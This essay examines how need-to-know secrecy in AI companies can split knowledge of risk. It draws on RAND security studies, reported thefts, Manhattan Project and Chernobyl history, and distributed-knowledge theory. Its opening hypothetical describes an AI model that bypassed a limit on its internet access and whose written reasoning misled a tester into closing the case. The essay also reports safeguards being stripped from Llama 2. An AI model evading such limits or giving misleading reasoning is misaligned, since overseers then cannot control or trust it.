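# Need-to-know secrecy inside AI companies and the splitting of knowledge about risk

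## What need-to-know rules are and what AI companies protect with them

Compartmentalization means dividing sensitive information into parts and giving each person only the parts their work requires. Armies and intelligence services have long done this, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now do it too, because rivals, criminals and foreign governments want their information. Compartmentalization makes theft harder, but it also means that people who hold different pieces of evidence about a danger may not be allowed to combine them.

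Suppose a company is about to let a new AI model work inside its own computer systems. A training engineer knows that a recent change in method has made the model's written reasoning an unreliable guide to what it does. A tester in another group knows that the model once bypassed a limit on its internet access, but she closed the case after finding an innocent explanation in its written reasoning. An administrator knows that next week the model will receive standing permission to change the company's code. The engineer's information undermines the tester's reason for closing the case, and the new permission makes her mistake more dangerous. Nobody has lied or been careless, but because the three work on separate restricted projects and have each signed a promise not to discuss their project with anyone outside it, nobody knows that the company has a problem.

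### The rule and its neighbours

Under a need-to-know rule, people get access to information only if their task requires it, even if they are senior and trusted. For example, a vice-president who does no work on a project does not get access to information about it.

Need-to-know rules differ from classification, which sorts information by how much damage its disclosure would do, though people often confuse the two. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, suggests that AI companies classify information as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted". These labels indicate how carefully staff should handle a document. Need-to-know rules limit which of the people trusted with a label may open a particular document, so two employees of equal standing can each hold documents that the other may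 not read.

Trade secrecy gives a company a claim in court against someone who takes valuable information that the company has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but it doesn't limit how many of its own employees the company may tell. A confidentiality agreement restricts what people do with information they already have, but not what they may learn. The RAND report recommends that employees sign a further agreement for each compartment they enter, to complement technical barriers, not to replace them.

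### How a person gets read in

When a company "reads in" someone to a project, it formally admits them and lets them discuss it with others who have been read in. In the version that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for protecting against insiders and organized criminals, each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its content, and the key matching codewords to projects is secret. The company keeps a list of who has access to each compartment and documents every change to it. New members take training on what information may cross the compartment's boundary and sign the agreement for its codeword. The login system then gives them access to the files, and monitoring software logs whatever passes between compartments.

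The paper follows an invented employee, Dr. Chen, under increasingly strict secrecy rules. She helps choose training data, and to do this well she must know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe varies with the data. With no rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under an informal need-to-know custom, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary of the part that concerns her. Under formal compartments, ALPINE for the recipe and SUMMIT for her team, a researcher inside ALPINE writes a sanitized summary and sends it through a logged channel. The software raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At the strictest setting, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Administrators with no access to the technical content route her request, a security officer reviews the answer,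 and the summary moves between compartments on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

She gets her answer every time because she knows that the recipe exists and what to ask about it. The tester in the earlier example sends no question because she has no idea that the training method has changed. Need-to-know rules work badly for facts that nobody thinks to request. The alert is also a problem because RAND treats a pattern of requests to many compartments as a possible sign of a spy, and a conscientious employee trying to work out a model's total risk would produce the same pattern.

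The stated purposes of compartments are to limit how much a single breach exposes and to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge of a company's most sensitive techniques. Restricting complete knowledge of a technique reduces leaks, but restricting complete knowledge of a danger leaves fewer people in a position to object.

### What the companies protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief pays none of that and can run the stolen model for a fraction of a cent per roughly thousand words. A thief can also remove the model's safety training. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey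 Ladish, a former member of the security team at the AI company Anthropic, described how his group had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, an openly released model, for a few hundred dollars. The adversaries range from lone hackers to the most capable states. RAND estimated that a top-priority operation by such a state would involve about a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

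Few employees need access to the weights. Most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and reading its outputs, which a software interface can allow without letting anyone copy the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more access. For everyone else, the restriction does little to reduce shared understanding, because they can still test the model and would learn almost nothing about whether it is dangerous from reading the raw weights.

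A model's architecture is how its parts are arranged and how it processes information. Architectures and training methods make up most of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. The likely thief is a rival company or a state with its own computing power, since the insights are worth little without it. Such a thief would gain a lot. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance. A stolen method also stays useful for later generations of models, whereas stolen weights give the thief a single model that becomes outdated.

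Methods are also much harder to contain than weights. Researchers need them to find improvements, engineers need them to make models run efficiently, and the knowledge is spread across code, slides, chat messages and people's memories. Participants in RAND's May 2025 workshop for the study pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call. Protecting methods therefore means restricting what people may say to each other, so a rule against theft begins to limit the knowledge a company needs to judge its own models, such as the training engineer's fact about method in the earlier example.

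A hazardous finding is a research result that could itself help someone cause harm, such as a detailed test of weapons-related ability. The RAND studies concentrate on the other two assets, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do suggest keeping techniques for AI in general separate from techniques specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. An adversary would not need much money to use such a finding, because clever prompting or further training on a small set of examples costs little. The researchers warn that small teams and even individuals could use these methods to amplify models that anyone can download. A leak could therefore make a weapon easier to obtain for people who would gain nothing from stealing an architecture.

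Judging from what their jobs involve, the testers who did the work need the details, the engineers who build safeguards need most of them, and the executives who decide on release need at least the conclusion. The document that would warn colleagues about a model is also the one an attacker would most want to read, so it is reasonable to restrict access. But each restriction excludes someone who might have connected the document's contents with other information.

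### The threat on record

AI companies have lost secrets to both insiders and outsiders. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, arrested in March 2024, on charges that he had taken for China thousands of confidential pages about the company's AI work. A Reuters report of November 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes the conviction and an earlier breach at OpenAI, in which an outsider took details about GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, its internal messaging service. This limited the breach, but it also means that every employee could read details worth stealing.

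The most recent case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a small audio recorder in a USB port behind the television of an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* (2026), he was not authorized to enter the room, where executives discussed research, products, commercial plans and dealings with government. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

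The authorities have not publicly established that any government was involved, and the accused man's lawyer denies foreign subterfuge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). But a court filing describes regular contact between the man and a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. None of the allegations has been tested at trial yet.

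The public accounts of the three cases don't mention stolen weights. The targets were documents, messages and conversations, which fits the view of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. Those experts ranked the recruiting and sounding-out of people above every other category of threat. The sample is poor because it includes only attempts that someone noticed and made public. Still, the recorder case is relevant to compartments because, if prosecutors are right, the engineer targeted the one room where the separate subjects came together. Anyone allowed to see across a company's compartments becomes the best target there, and any plan to give someone the whole picture of risk has to account for that.

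The filing also alleges that he prepared by using an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to look up which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. In July, three months before the arrest, the RAND authors had warned that internal AI tools with broad access might expose restricted information to unauthorized staff. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had put any need-to-know rule on the information he looked up.

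### What RAND's security levels ask about access

RAND grades protection from 1 to 5 by the strongest adversary a company could expect to stop. Level 1 stops amateurs and requires few limits on access, so any logged-in employee can still read any team's research. The requirements grow quickly from level 2 upward, and they differ between weights, which are one file, and methods, which are scattered.

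| Level | Adversary it should stop | Access to weights | Access to architectures and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a log of every sensitive interaction | Managers share research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer authorized people, who work through an interface that resists copying; more than one person must approve sensitive steps | Formal compartments with codewords, lists of names and separate agreements |
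| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no personal devices nearby | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on an isolated network; supervision of everyone who has access | Staff of the most sensitive compartments work in one only |

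The experts whom RAND interviewed for the 2024 study disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on "the low tens"; others thought so small a group unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better interfaces reduce the disagreement, because staff who can use a model without being able to copy it don't need that authorization. Methods can't be protected this way, because people have to understand a method to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem at level 5, where the ban on working in two compartments is hard on researchers who "often need to integrate insights across multiple domains". Judging a model's total risk also requires integrating insights in this way.

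Both studies set out to measure protection against theft, so a company could score well on every row of the table even if no one in it had a full view of a danger. Some designs, covered later, try to avoid this. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most companies were between levels 2 and 3, and RAND judged in the same year that nobody could yet reach level 5. Those estimates are old, and practice may have been looser than either suggested. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the safety research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail level 2.

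### Too open and too closed at once

The best-documented example of compartments in an AI company comes from OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times, relying on unnamed people close to the company, reported a system that staff called "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025) summarizes the report as saying that the company shared information about a project only with team members cleared for it, and that for its most important projects it restricted access to code, data and even conversations. One of these projects was o1, codenamed "Strawberry", the first OpenAI model to work through long written reasoning before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, only colleagues with clearance could discuss o1 with the people building it.

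The rules caused considerable friction and slowed work between teams. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that things had since improved and that more staff now had access to the particular projects they needed without seeing the rest. The newspaper linked the tighter rules to the January 2025 release of a competing model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had allegedly trained it on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident.

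The Reuters report of November 2026 gives a very different picture of the same company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The size of the repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor all the critical details of its models. One of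 the sources said that in August the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it.

These accounts can both be true, because tenting governs whom an employee may talk to, while permissions on a repository govern which files an employee may open, and a company can tighten one and neglect the other. Both accounts rest mainly on anonymous sources, and Reuters' sources speak of the repository partly in the past tense, so it is unclear how far the open code and the tenting overlapped. In a company that restricted conversation but left its code open, a thief with one stolen password could read how a project works. A worried colleague on the next team could perhaps read the same files, but could not ask the people who wrote them what had gone wrong in testing, which code seldom records.

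### How much an insider knows

How much actually stays hidden also differs from what companies' rules prescribe. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies, tried to estimate the difference inside access makes in a 2026 post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He estimated that a technical employee "probably closes more than half" of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher such as himself and an AI company's chief executive, even allowing for compartments. He also guessed that the information from a job inside would be about as useful to him as seeing now everything that will be semi-public in 2.5 months, rumours included. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he is "not very sure" of his conclusion and would like someone to run a proper survey.

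He thinks the gap is small because most company secrets matter little for safety. Models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, although their makers have less computing power and worse data, so he doubts that the leading companies have much "secret sauce". He also doesn't think that any publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1, a 2018 ancestor of today's models, is important for understanding alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Commenters disputed parts of this. One wrote that people inside a company are thinking about an idea years before the company knows it will work, and that many trade secrets seem to have stayed secret. The freely available models may have kept up by distillation, which means training on the output of the closed ones.

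Shlegeris makes exceptions, and they matter more for compartments than his average does. He considers the details of alignment training, and of how companies handle the problems that arise in it, the most important knowledge that insiders have and outsiders lack. He also thinks training models to reason in writing before they answer was one of the few innovations in method that mattered for safety. OpenAI kept that work quiet for about ten months before it released o1, so one of the few secrets on his list came from a tightly restricted project. His estimate is also about what would help an outsider think about AI in general. Whether a particular model is dangerous can depend on a single fact about its training and a single test result, and an employee who knows most of what the chief executive knows may still lack one of them. He expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to widen if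 one company pulls well ahead of the rest, because it would then have less reason to release its models quickly and the gossip might stop.

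## Nuclear precedents: the Manhattan Project and Chernobyl

Army officers and scientists worked out much of today's need-to-know practice during the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the project was the model for secret government programs through the Cold War and after. Several scientists who worked under its commander's need-to-know rule later told Congress about the harm they thought it had done.

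### Groves's rule and his reasons

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942 until the end of 1946. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wrote that each man should know what his own job required "and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, quotes the passage along with his reasons. The rule protected the secret, but Groves also believed it made his people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to make a product, not to add to their scientific knowledge.

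In 1954, General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified at the security clearance hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, quotes his testimony that he hadn't told even the heads of his laboratories about the whole project. He said it held so much of scientific interest that "they would never do their own job" if they knew about all of it.

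Some of the secrecy may have been meant to prevent interference with the project rather than to thwart enemies or improve efficiency. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that a project of this kind needed secrecy "to avoid interference with any such command". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a companion to his book on nuclear secrecy, points out that the project's leaders had a practical reason to fear Congress, which could have stopped the project by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate. German knowledge of the bomb probably couldn't have stopped it. Groves applied his rule to members of Congress too. The War Department did not brief three leaders of the House until February 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year. A company can have the same mixture of motives, and the restrictions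 look the same to employees whichever motive is behind them.

Groves intended someone to remain in charge of the whole project despite the rule. He wrote in the opening pages of his memoir, partly reproduced in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), that the project always kept authority and responsibility together. The Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project.

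Read literally, the need-to-know rule also entitles workers to any fact their jobs require, including facts about what might kill them. But whoever decides what a job requires must understand both the job and the secret. At Oak Ridge, according to Feynman's account below, the Army officers who decided this understood only part of the secret.

### Three sites under one rule

Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium in reactors, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Most workers knew only about their own site, and most didn't know what it was making. Under the project's regulations, they worked in small teams that were not allowed to inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials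 among many suppliers.

At Y-12, Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials went further and gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. This is worse for safety than saying nothing, because employees who believe a false account have no reason to ask whether the material is dangerous, as they might if they knew they had been told nothing.

In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on detailed rules for what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The rules allowed them to exchange only data that would help the work at both places, barred information about production reactors, weapons and timetables, and named the people who could take part. The two sites could discuss the most sensitive matters only when Oppenheimer or one designated group leader visited Chicago. Los Alamos therefore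 had no routine way to learn how Hanford's reactors would make the plutonium it had to turn into a weapon. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the terms were too strict. Six months before the agreement, Compton had suggested that the project should have more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization".

The scientists at Los Alamos won an exception to compartmentalization. Oppenheimer insisted that they needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems, and Groves tolerated these at an isolated site where guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. The laboratory still had internal divisions. Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's June 1943 memorandum on sharing information as an attempt to find a middle ground between the total exchange most of the scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling compartmentalization".

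The exception didn't cover everyone at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, then a junior physicist, describes a group of young soldiers with engineering talent whom the Army had assigned to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. The group had solved three problems in nine months when Feynman took it over. Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the purpose of the work, and the soldiers began inventing better methods and working nights. They solved nine problems in the next three months. Feynman gives the explanation most of the credit, but he had also replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, and the group had started running several problems through the machines at once. The explanation alone probably doesn't account for the whole ninefold gain, but the result is hard to reconcile with Groves's belief that people work best when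 they know only their own task.

### The solution in the water tank

The best-known safety failure attributed to the rule happened at Oak Ridge. By Feynman's account, Los Alamos had been sending the plant instructions for measuring how much uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, its samples contained, but the staff kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, and he finally went despite the Army's objection that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

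The Army had considered this danger. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, perhaps 20 kilograms, and knew that the plant would never hold that much. They didn't know that neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction, are far more effective once water has slowed them down. Feynman said that in water, less than a tenth of that amount, perhaps a hundredth, could start a reaction. It would not explode like a bomb, but its radiation would kill people nearby. The officers wrongly concluded that the plant was safe because they knew only part of the secret.

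Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where material would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, on the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, dates the trip to 1944. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but not the many boxes on the other side of the same wall, which would do little to block neutrons. The remedies were fairly easy. The plant could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and space out the boxes.

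Before Feynman left, Oppenheimer named the technically able people at Oak Ridge who had to attend the meeting and understand the problem. If they weren't there, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant". They attended, but the lieutenant escorting Feynman said the colonel wanted him to give them instructions without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people can't obey rules unless they understand the reasons, and repeated that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they received a full explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The plant then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers designed the next building so that one stuck valve could not cause a dangerous accumulation.

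Oppenheimer's condition worked because it made the person imposing secrecy responsible for its consequences. Los Alamos had the knowledge, the Oak Ridge workers faced the danger, and the Army kept the knowledge from the workers. As long as everyone assumed that Los Alamos was looking after the physics, the colonel could restrict the explanation without having to answer for the result. Once Feynman had delivered the condition, the colonel could withhold the explanation only by running the plant without the laboratory's assurance that it was safe.

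Feynman told the story decades later as a comedy, with himself as the unlikely hero. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, warns that the "absurd" way of telling the project's history is fun but makes too light of what secrecy did. Earlier testimony supports the core of the story. In late 1945 the chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee that the staff of Y-12 had learned of the danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit before they began producing highly enriched solutions. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites a conflicting private account from 1988, in which J. M. Googin said that the staff already knew a chain reaction was possible and had designed their equipment for it. The visitor suggested a larger safety margin, which they adopted, though later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

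In all three accounts, a Los Alamos scientist brings better safety information to the plant, but the accounts differ on how much the staff already knew. Urey's carries some weight because he gave it within about a year of the events. Googin's measurements show that the equipment would have been safe, but nobody could have relied on them before they were made. The episode is therefore good evidence that safety knowledge reached Oak Ridge by luck, but much weaker evidence that the plant was about to have a disaster.

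### Szilard's eighteen months

The physicist Leo Szilard blamed compartmentalization for delaying the bomb itself. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium-235 for a weapon. They had failed to put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". He estimated that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier".

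Szilard's own dates don't support the number. He said the Americans should have reached the conclusion in the fall of 1940, and that British scientists, who did not work in compartments, reached it and told Washington in the middle of 1941, about nine months later. An earlier start might have saved more time afterward, but he would have had to show how.

The delay he described also happened before Groves arrived. Szilard dated compartmentalization in the project from November 1940, "before the Army was in the picture". A civilian committee of leading scientists and administrators had adopted compartmentalization that year, largely to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Its secretary later judged that the rigid compartments had not been necessary, although they had probably made the services readier to trust the committee. Part of the delay came from individuals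 who were more secretive than the rules required. For example, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of the British report.

Szilard supported some forms of secrecy. He had led the effort to persuade physicists to stop publishing on uranium in 1939, and he was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940. One paper that the Americans held back showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the war struggling to obtain heavy water instead. Under the review procedure that followed in June 1940, sensitive papers still went to a limited number of researchers. This kept results from Germany while letting some American colleagues read them. Szilard objected to the further step of dividing those colleagues from one another.

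The years when Groves was in charge provide better evidence against the rule. The Navy had developed a way of enriching uranium with heat, and Groves knew in December 1942 that it had a working pilot plant, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. The Navy's scientist asked the project for information and apparently got no answer. According to Szilard, at least two scientists broke the rules to tell Oppenheimer about the method, and his laboratory then officially requested information it already had. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Compartments explain only part of the delay, because Groves, the one man with access to everything, had known about the Navy's plant for well over a year without recognizing its use to the project.

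Groves attributed Szilard's hostility to ambition. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled a warning from James Conant, one of the project's civilian leaders, that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented anyone else who ran it. Groves also had a wider view of the work than his critics. According to Stanley Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), he understood that the scientists' contributions were crucial but were only one of many critical components. An hour lost by a physicist in Chicago might not delay the bomb if everyone was waiting for a factory.

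Szilard's general complaint is better supported than Groves's claim about efficiency. The Navy's method and the calculating group both count against the idea that ignorance kept people productive, and Groves offered little support for it beyond his own conviction. The physicist James Franck conceded after the war that the officers "had to be" unrelenting, and still spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Wellerstein's word "stifling" also supports Szilard's complaint. But none of this evidence establishes the figure of eighteen months. Nobody can measure how much harm full obedience to the rules would have done either, because the scientists did not obey them. Men from other sites would drop into Szilard's office to tell him things he wasn't supposed to know, asking only that he not reveal to the Army who had told him.

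### Secrets that got out anyway

The system seems to have worked against Germany, since the project's leaders reported in early 1944 that they had found no Axis espionage. It did not stop Soviet agents, who obtained information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. Their greatest success came at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, passed on details of the bomb. The project's counterintelligence staff learned of the Los Alamos leak only in the late summer of 1945, after the war. The staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, many of which turned out to involve carelessness.

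Compartments could do little to stop Fuchs, who belonged to the British team at the laboratory and learned much of what he passed on through his work. The open discussion there may have let him learn more, so Oppenheimer's exception perhaps weakened security while helping the physics. Secrets also leaked from the closed laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago.

### Chernobyl

Some forty years after Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge, the staff of another nuclear plant lacked the same kind of information, and this time nobody made sure they understood it. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely accepted the Soviet account that year. In 1992 the group revised its judgment in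 *The Chernobyl Accident*, usually known as INSAG-7, and gave much more weight to the reactor's design and the institutions behind it.

The reactor was a Soviet RBMK, which uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Its power tended to rise when the cooling water turned to steam, because steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. The control rods, which absorb neutrons, also had a defect. Operators pushed them into the core to reduce power, and the emergency button drove them all in at once. But a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a fully withdrawn rod started moving down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised the power there for a few seconds. This "positive scram effect" (a scram is an emergency shutdown) became dangerous when almost all the rods were out.

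Earlier warnings had come from other reactors of the same type. In 1975, part of the fuel in the first reactor at Leningrad overheated and failed as operators were bringing the reactor back to power. According to INSAG-7, this accident and a 1982 fuel failure at another Chernobyl reactor had already revealed major weaknesses in the RBMK. In 1983, tests during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed the positive scram effect directly.

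The organizations that designed the RBMK had this knowledge, but little or none of it reached the people running the reactors. According to INSAG-7, the operating organizations exchanged so little information after the Leningrad accident that Chernobyl's staff did not know its nature and causes. Divisions between institutions kept the staff uninformed, whether or not anyone intended secrecy. After Ignalina, the chief designer did inform the other RBMK plants and said that the design would change. It didn't, and the plants never added the precautions he recommended to their operating instructions. People in the industry apparently thought that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. Secrecy therefore only partly explains Chernobyl, since a warning reached the plants and the operators on the night shift still did not know about the danger.

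The operators had a rule that would have helped them, which required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. On the night of the accident they had about eight. They thought the limit was for controlling how power was distributed through the reactor, and nobody had told them that below it the emergency shutdown could increase power. When they pressed the shutdown button, power surged within seconds. INSAG-7 concludes that the rods may have made the decisive final contribution to the accident. It does not excuse the operators, who had departed from the test plan and let the reactor drift into an unstable state, but they took those risks believing that the emergency shutdown would always work.

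### A design and a hazard

Withholding a design from workers is different from withholding information about a hazard they are exposed to. The Oak Ridge machinists who saw only part of a blueprint lost nothing they needed to stay safe, and the project gained some security. The staff who handled uranium solutions without knowing about slow neutrons could have died as a result. The Army gained almost no security by keeping this information from them, because German scientists were already searching for materials to slow neutrons in a reactor.

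Giving people an instruction without explaining the hazard is also not enough. The colonel at Oak Ridge wanted to hand the staff a list of rules, and Chernobyl's operators had something close to that in the 15-rod limit. People who have a rule without its reason can't tell harmless violations from fatal ones, and under pressure they will treat a safety limit as one more production target. Chernobyl's operators needed one sentence about the shutdown system, which would have revealed nothing of value about how to build an RBMK.

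The distinction between information about a danger and information about a design is harder to apply when explaining one means explaining the other. Feynman's lecture came close to explaining the design, since it covered neutrons, spacing and cadmium. As he tells it, the colonel had to decide whether information about how the bomb worked should be in the plant at all. The colonel could decide in five minutes because Feynman, who understood both the secret and the danger, was in his office and would not vouch for the plant until the colonel decided. AI companies face a similar overlap when a model's architecture determines whether anyone can check its reasoning.

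## How a danger can be known in pieces and by no one as a whole

According to Feynman, the staff at Oak Ridge knew that they would soon be handling purified uranium dissolved in water, and physicists at Los Alamos knew that water makes even a small amount of it dangerous. Together these facts implied that the plant was unsafe, but nobody knew this before Segrè's visit. Computer scientists have an exact definition of this situation, and a few short calculations show when a group can discover such a danger without revealing its secrets.

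### What a group can know

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, defined distributed knowledge for networks of computers, but the definition also works for people. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if someone who knew everything each member knows would know the claim. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook the two wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, puts this in terms of possible situations. Each member's information rules out some situations, and the group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation that no member's information rules out.

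Suppose an intruder has broken into exactly one of a company's four servers. Ana has established that it isn't server 1, Ben that it isn't server 2, and Chloe that it isn't server 3. Each of them still has three possibilities left. Their findings together leave only server 4, so the group has distributed knowledge that the intruder is there, though none of them knows it individually. If Ben and Chloe tell Ana what they found, she knows the answer. If Ana then tells Ben and Chloe in separate private messages, everyone knows, but Ben can't be sure that Chloe does. If Ana instead tells them both at one meeting, the answer becomes common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

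Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step in which distributed knowledge becomes something that somebody knows. Their example is a deadlock, in which several programs each wait for another to finish. No single program has enough information to detect this, so a detection program has to collect the pieces. Need-to-know rules obstruct fact discovery when the pieces are in different compartments. Ordinary divisions between departments can do the same, as at General Motors, where engineers who knew that an ignition switch could slip did not know that this would disable the airbags.

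Even when everyone knows a fact, it can matter whether it is common knowledge, so that everyone also knows that the others know it. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children, Alice and Bob, have muddy foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, and both always say no. If he first tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, both still say no the first time. Alice then realizes that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. Telling each child privately would not have let them work this out. A company that briefs its staff one at a time and forbids them to compare notes may leave them in a similar position, each aware of a danger but unsure whether anyone else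 would support an objection.

The definitions leave out two things that matter in a company. Under them, a group knows everything that follows from its combined facts, however hard the inference is, but an employee with access to a huge shared code repository doesn't know everything in it. They also cover only what is known for certain, while most evidence about an AI model just makes a danger more or less likely.

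### Three all-clears and a 69% risk

Suppose one in a hundred new models has a certain dangerous flaw. Three teams, each in its own compartment, look for different warning signs. Each sign appears in 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, and within each group the signs occur independently of one another. A team must raise an alarm if it puts the chance of a flaw at 20% or more.

This time all three signs appear. To update on a sign, multiply the odds of a flaw by six, starting from 1 to 99.

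| Signs taken into account | Odds of a flaw | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 6 to 99 | 5.7% |
| Two | 36 to 99 | 26.7% |
| Three | 216 to 99 | 68.6% |

Each team sees one sign, correctly works out a risk of about 6% and reports "no concern". The board therefore receives three reports of "no concern" about a model that is more likely flawed than not. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 have the flaw and 216 of those show all three signs, while only 99 of the 99,000 sound models do. So 216 of the 315 models that show all three signs are flawed.

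The board learns nothing from the three reports. A single sign can never raise a team's estimate above 20%, so each team would have written "no concern" whether or not it had seen its sign. If the board understood this, it would keep its own estimate at 1%. If it took "no concern" to mean that the team had looked and found nothing, it would wrongly lower its estimate to about 0.1%.

Lowering the threshold to 5% would make each team raise an alarm whenever it saw its sign. Since about 27% of sound models show at least one sign, the company would often be investigating false alarms. It would do better to keep the 20% threshold and have someone combine the teams' evidence before applying it.

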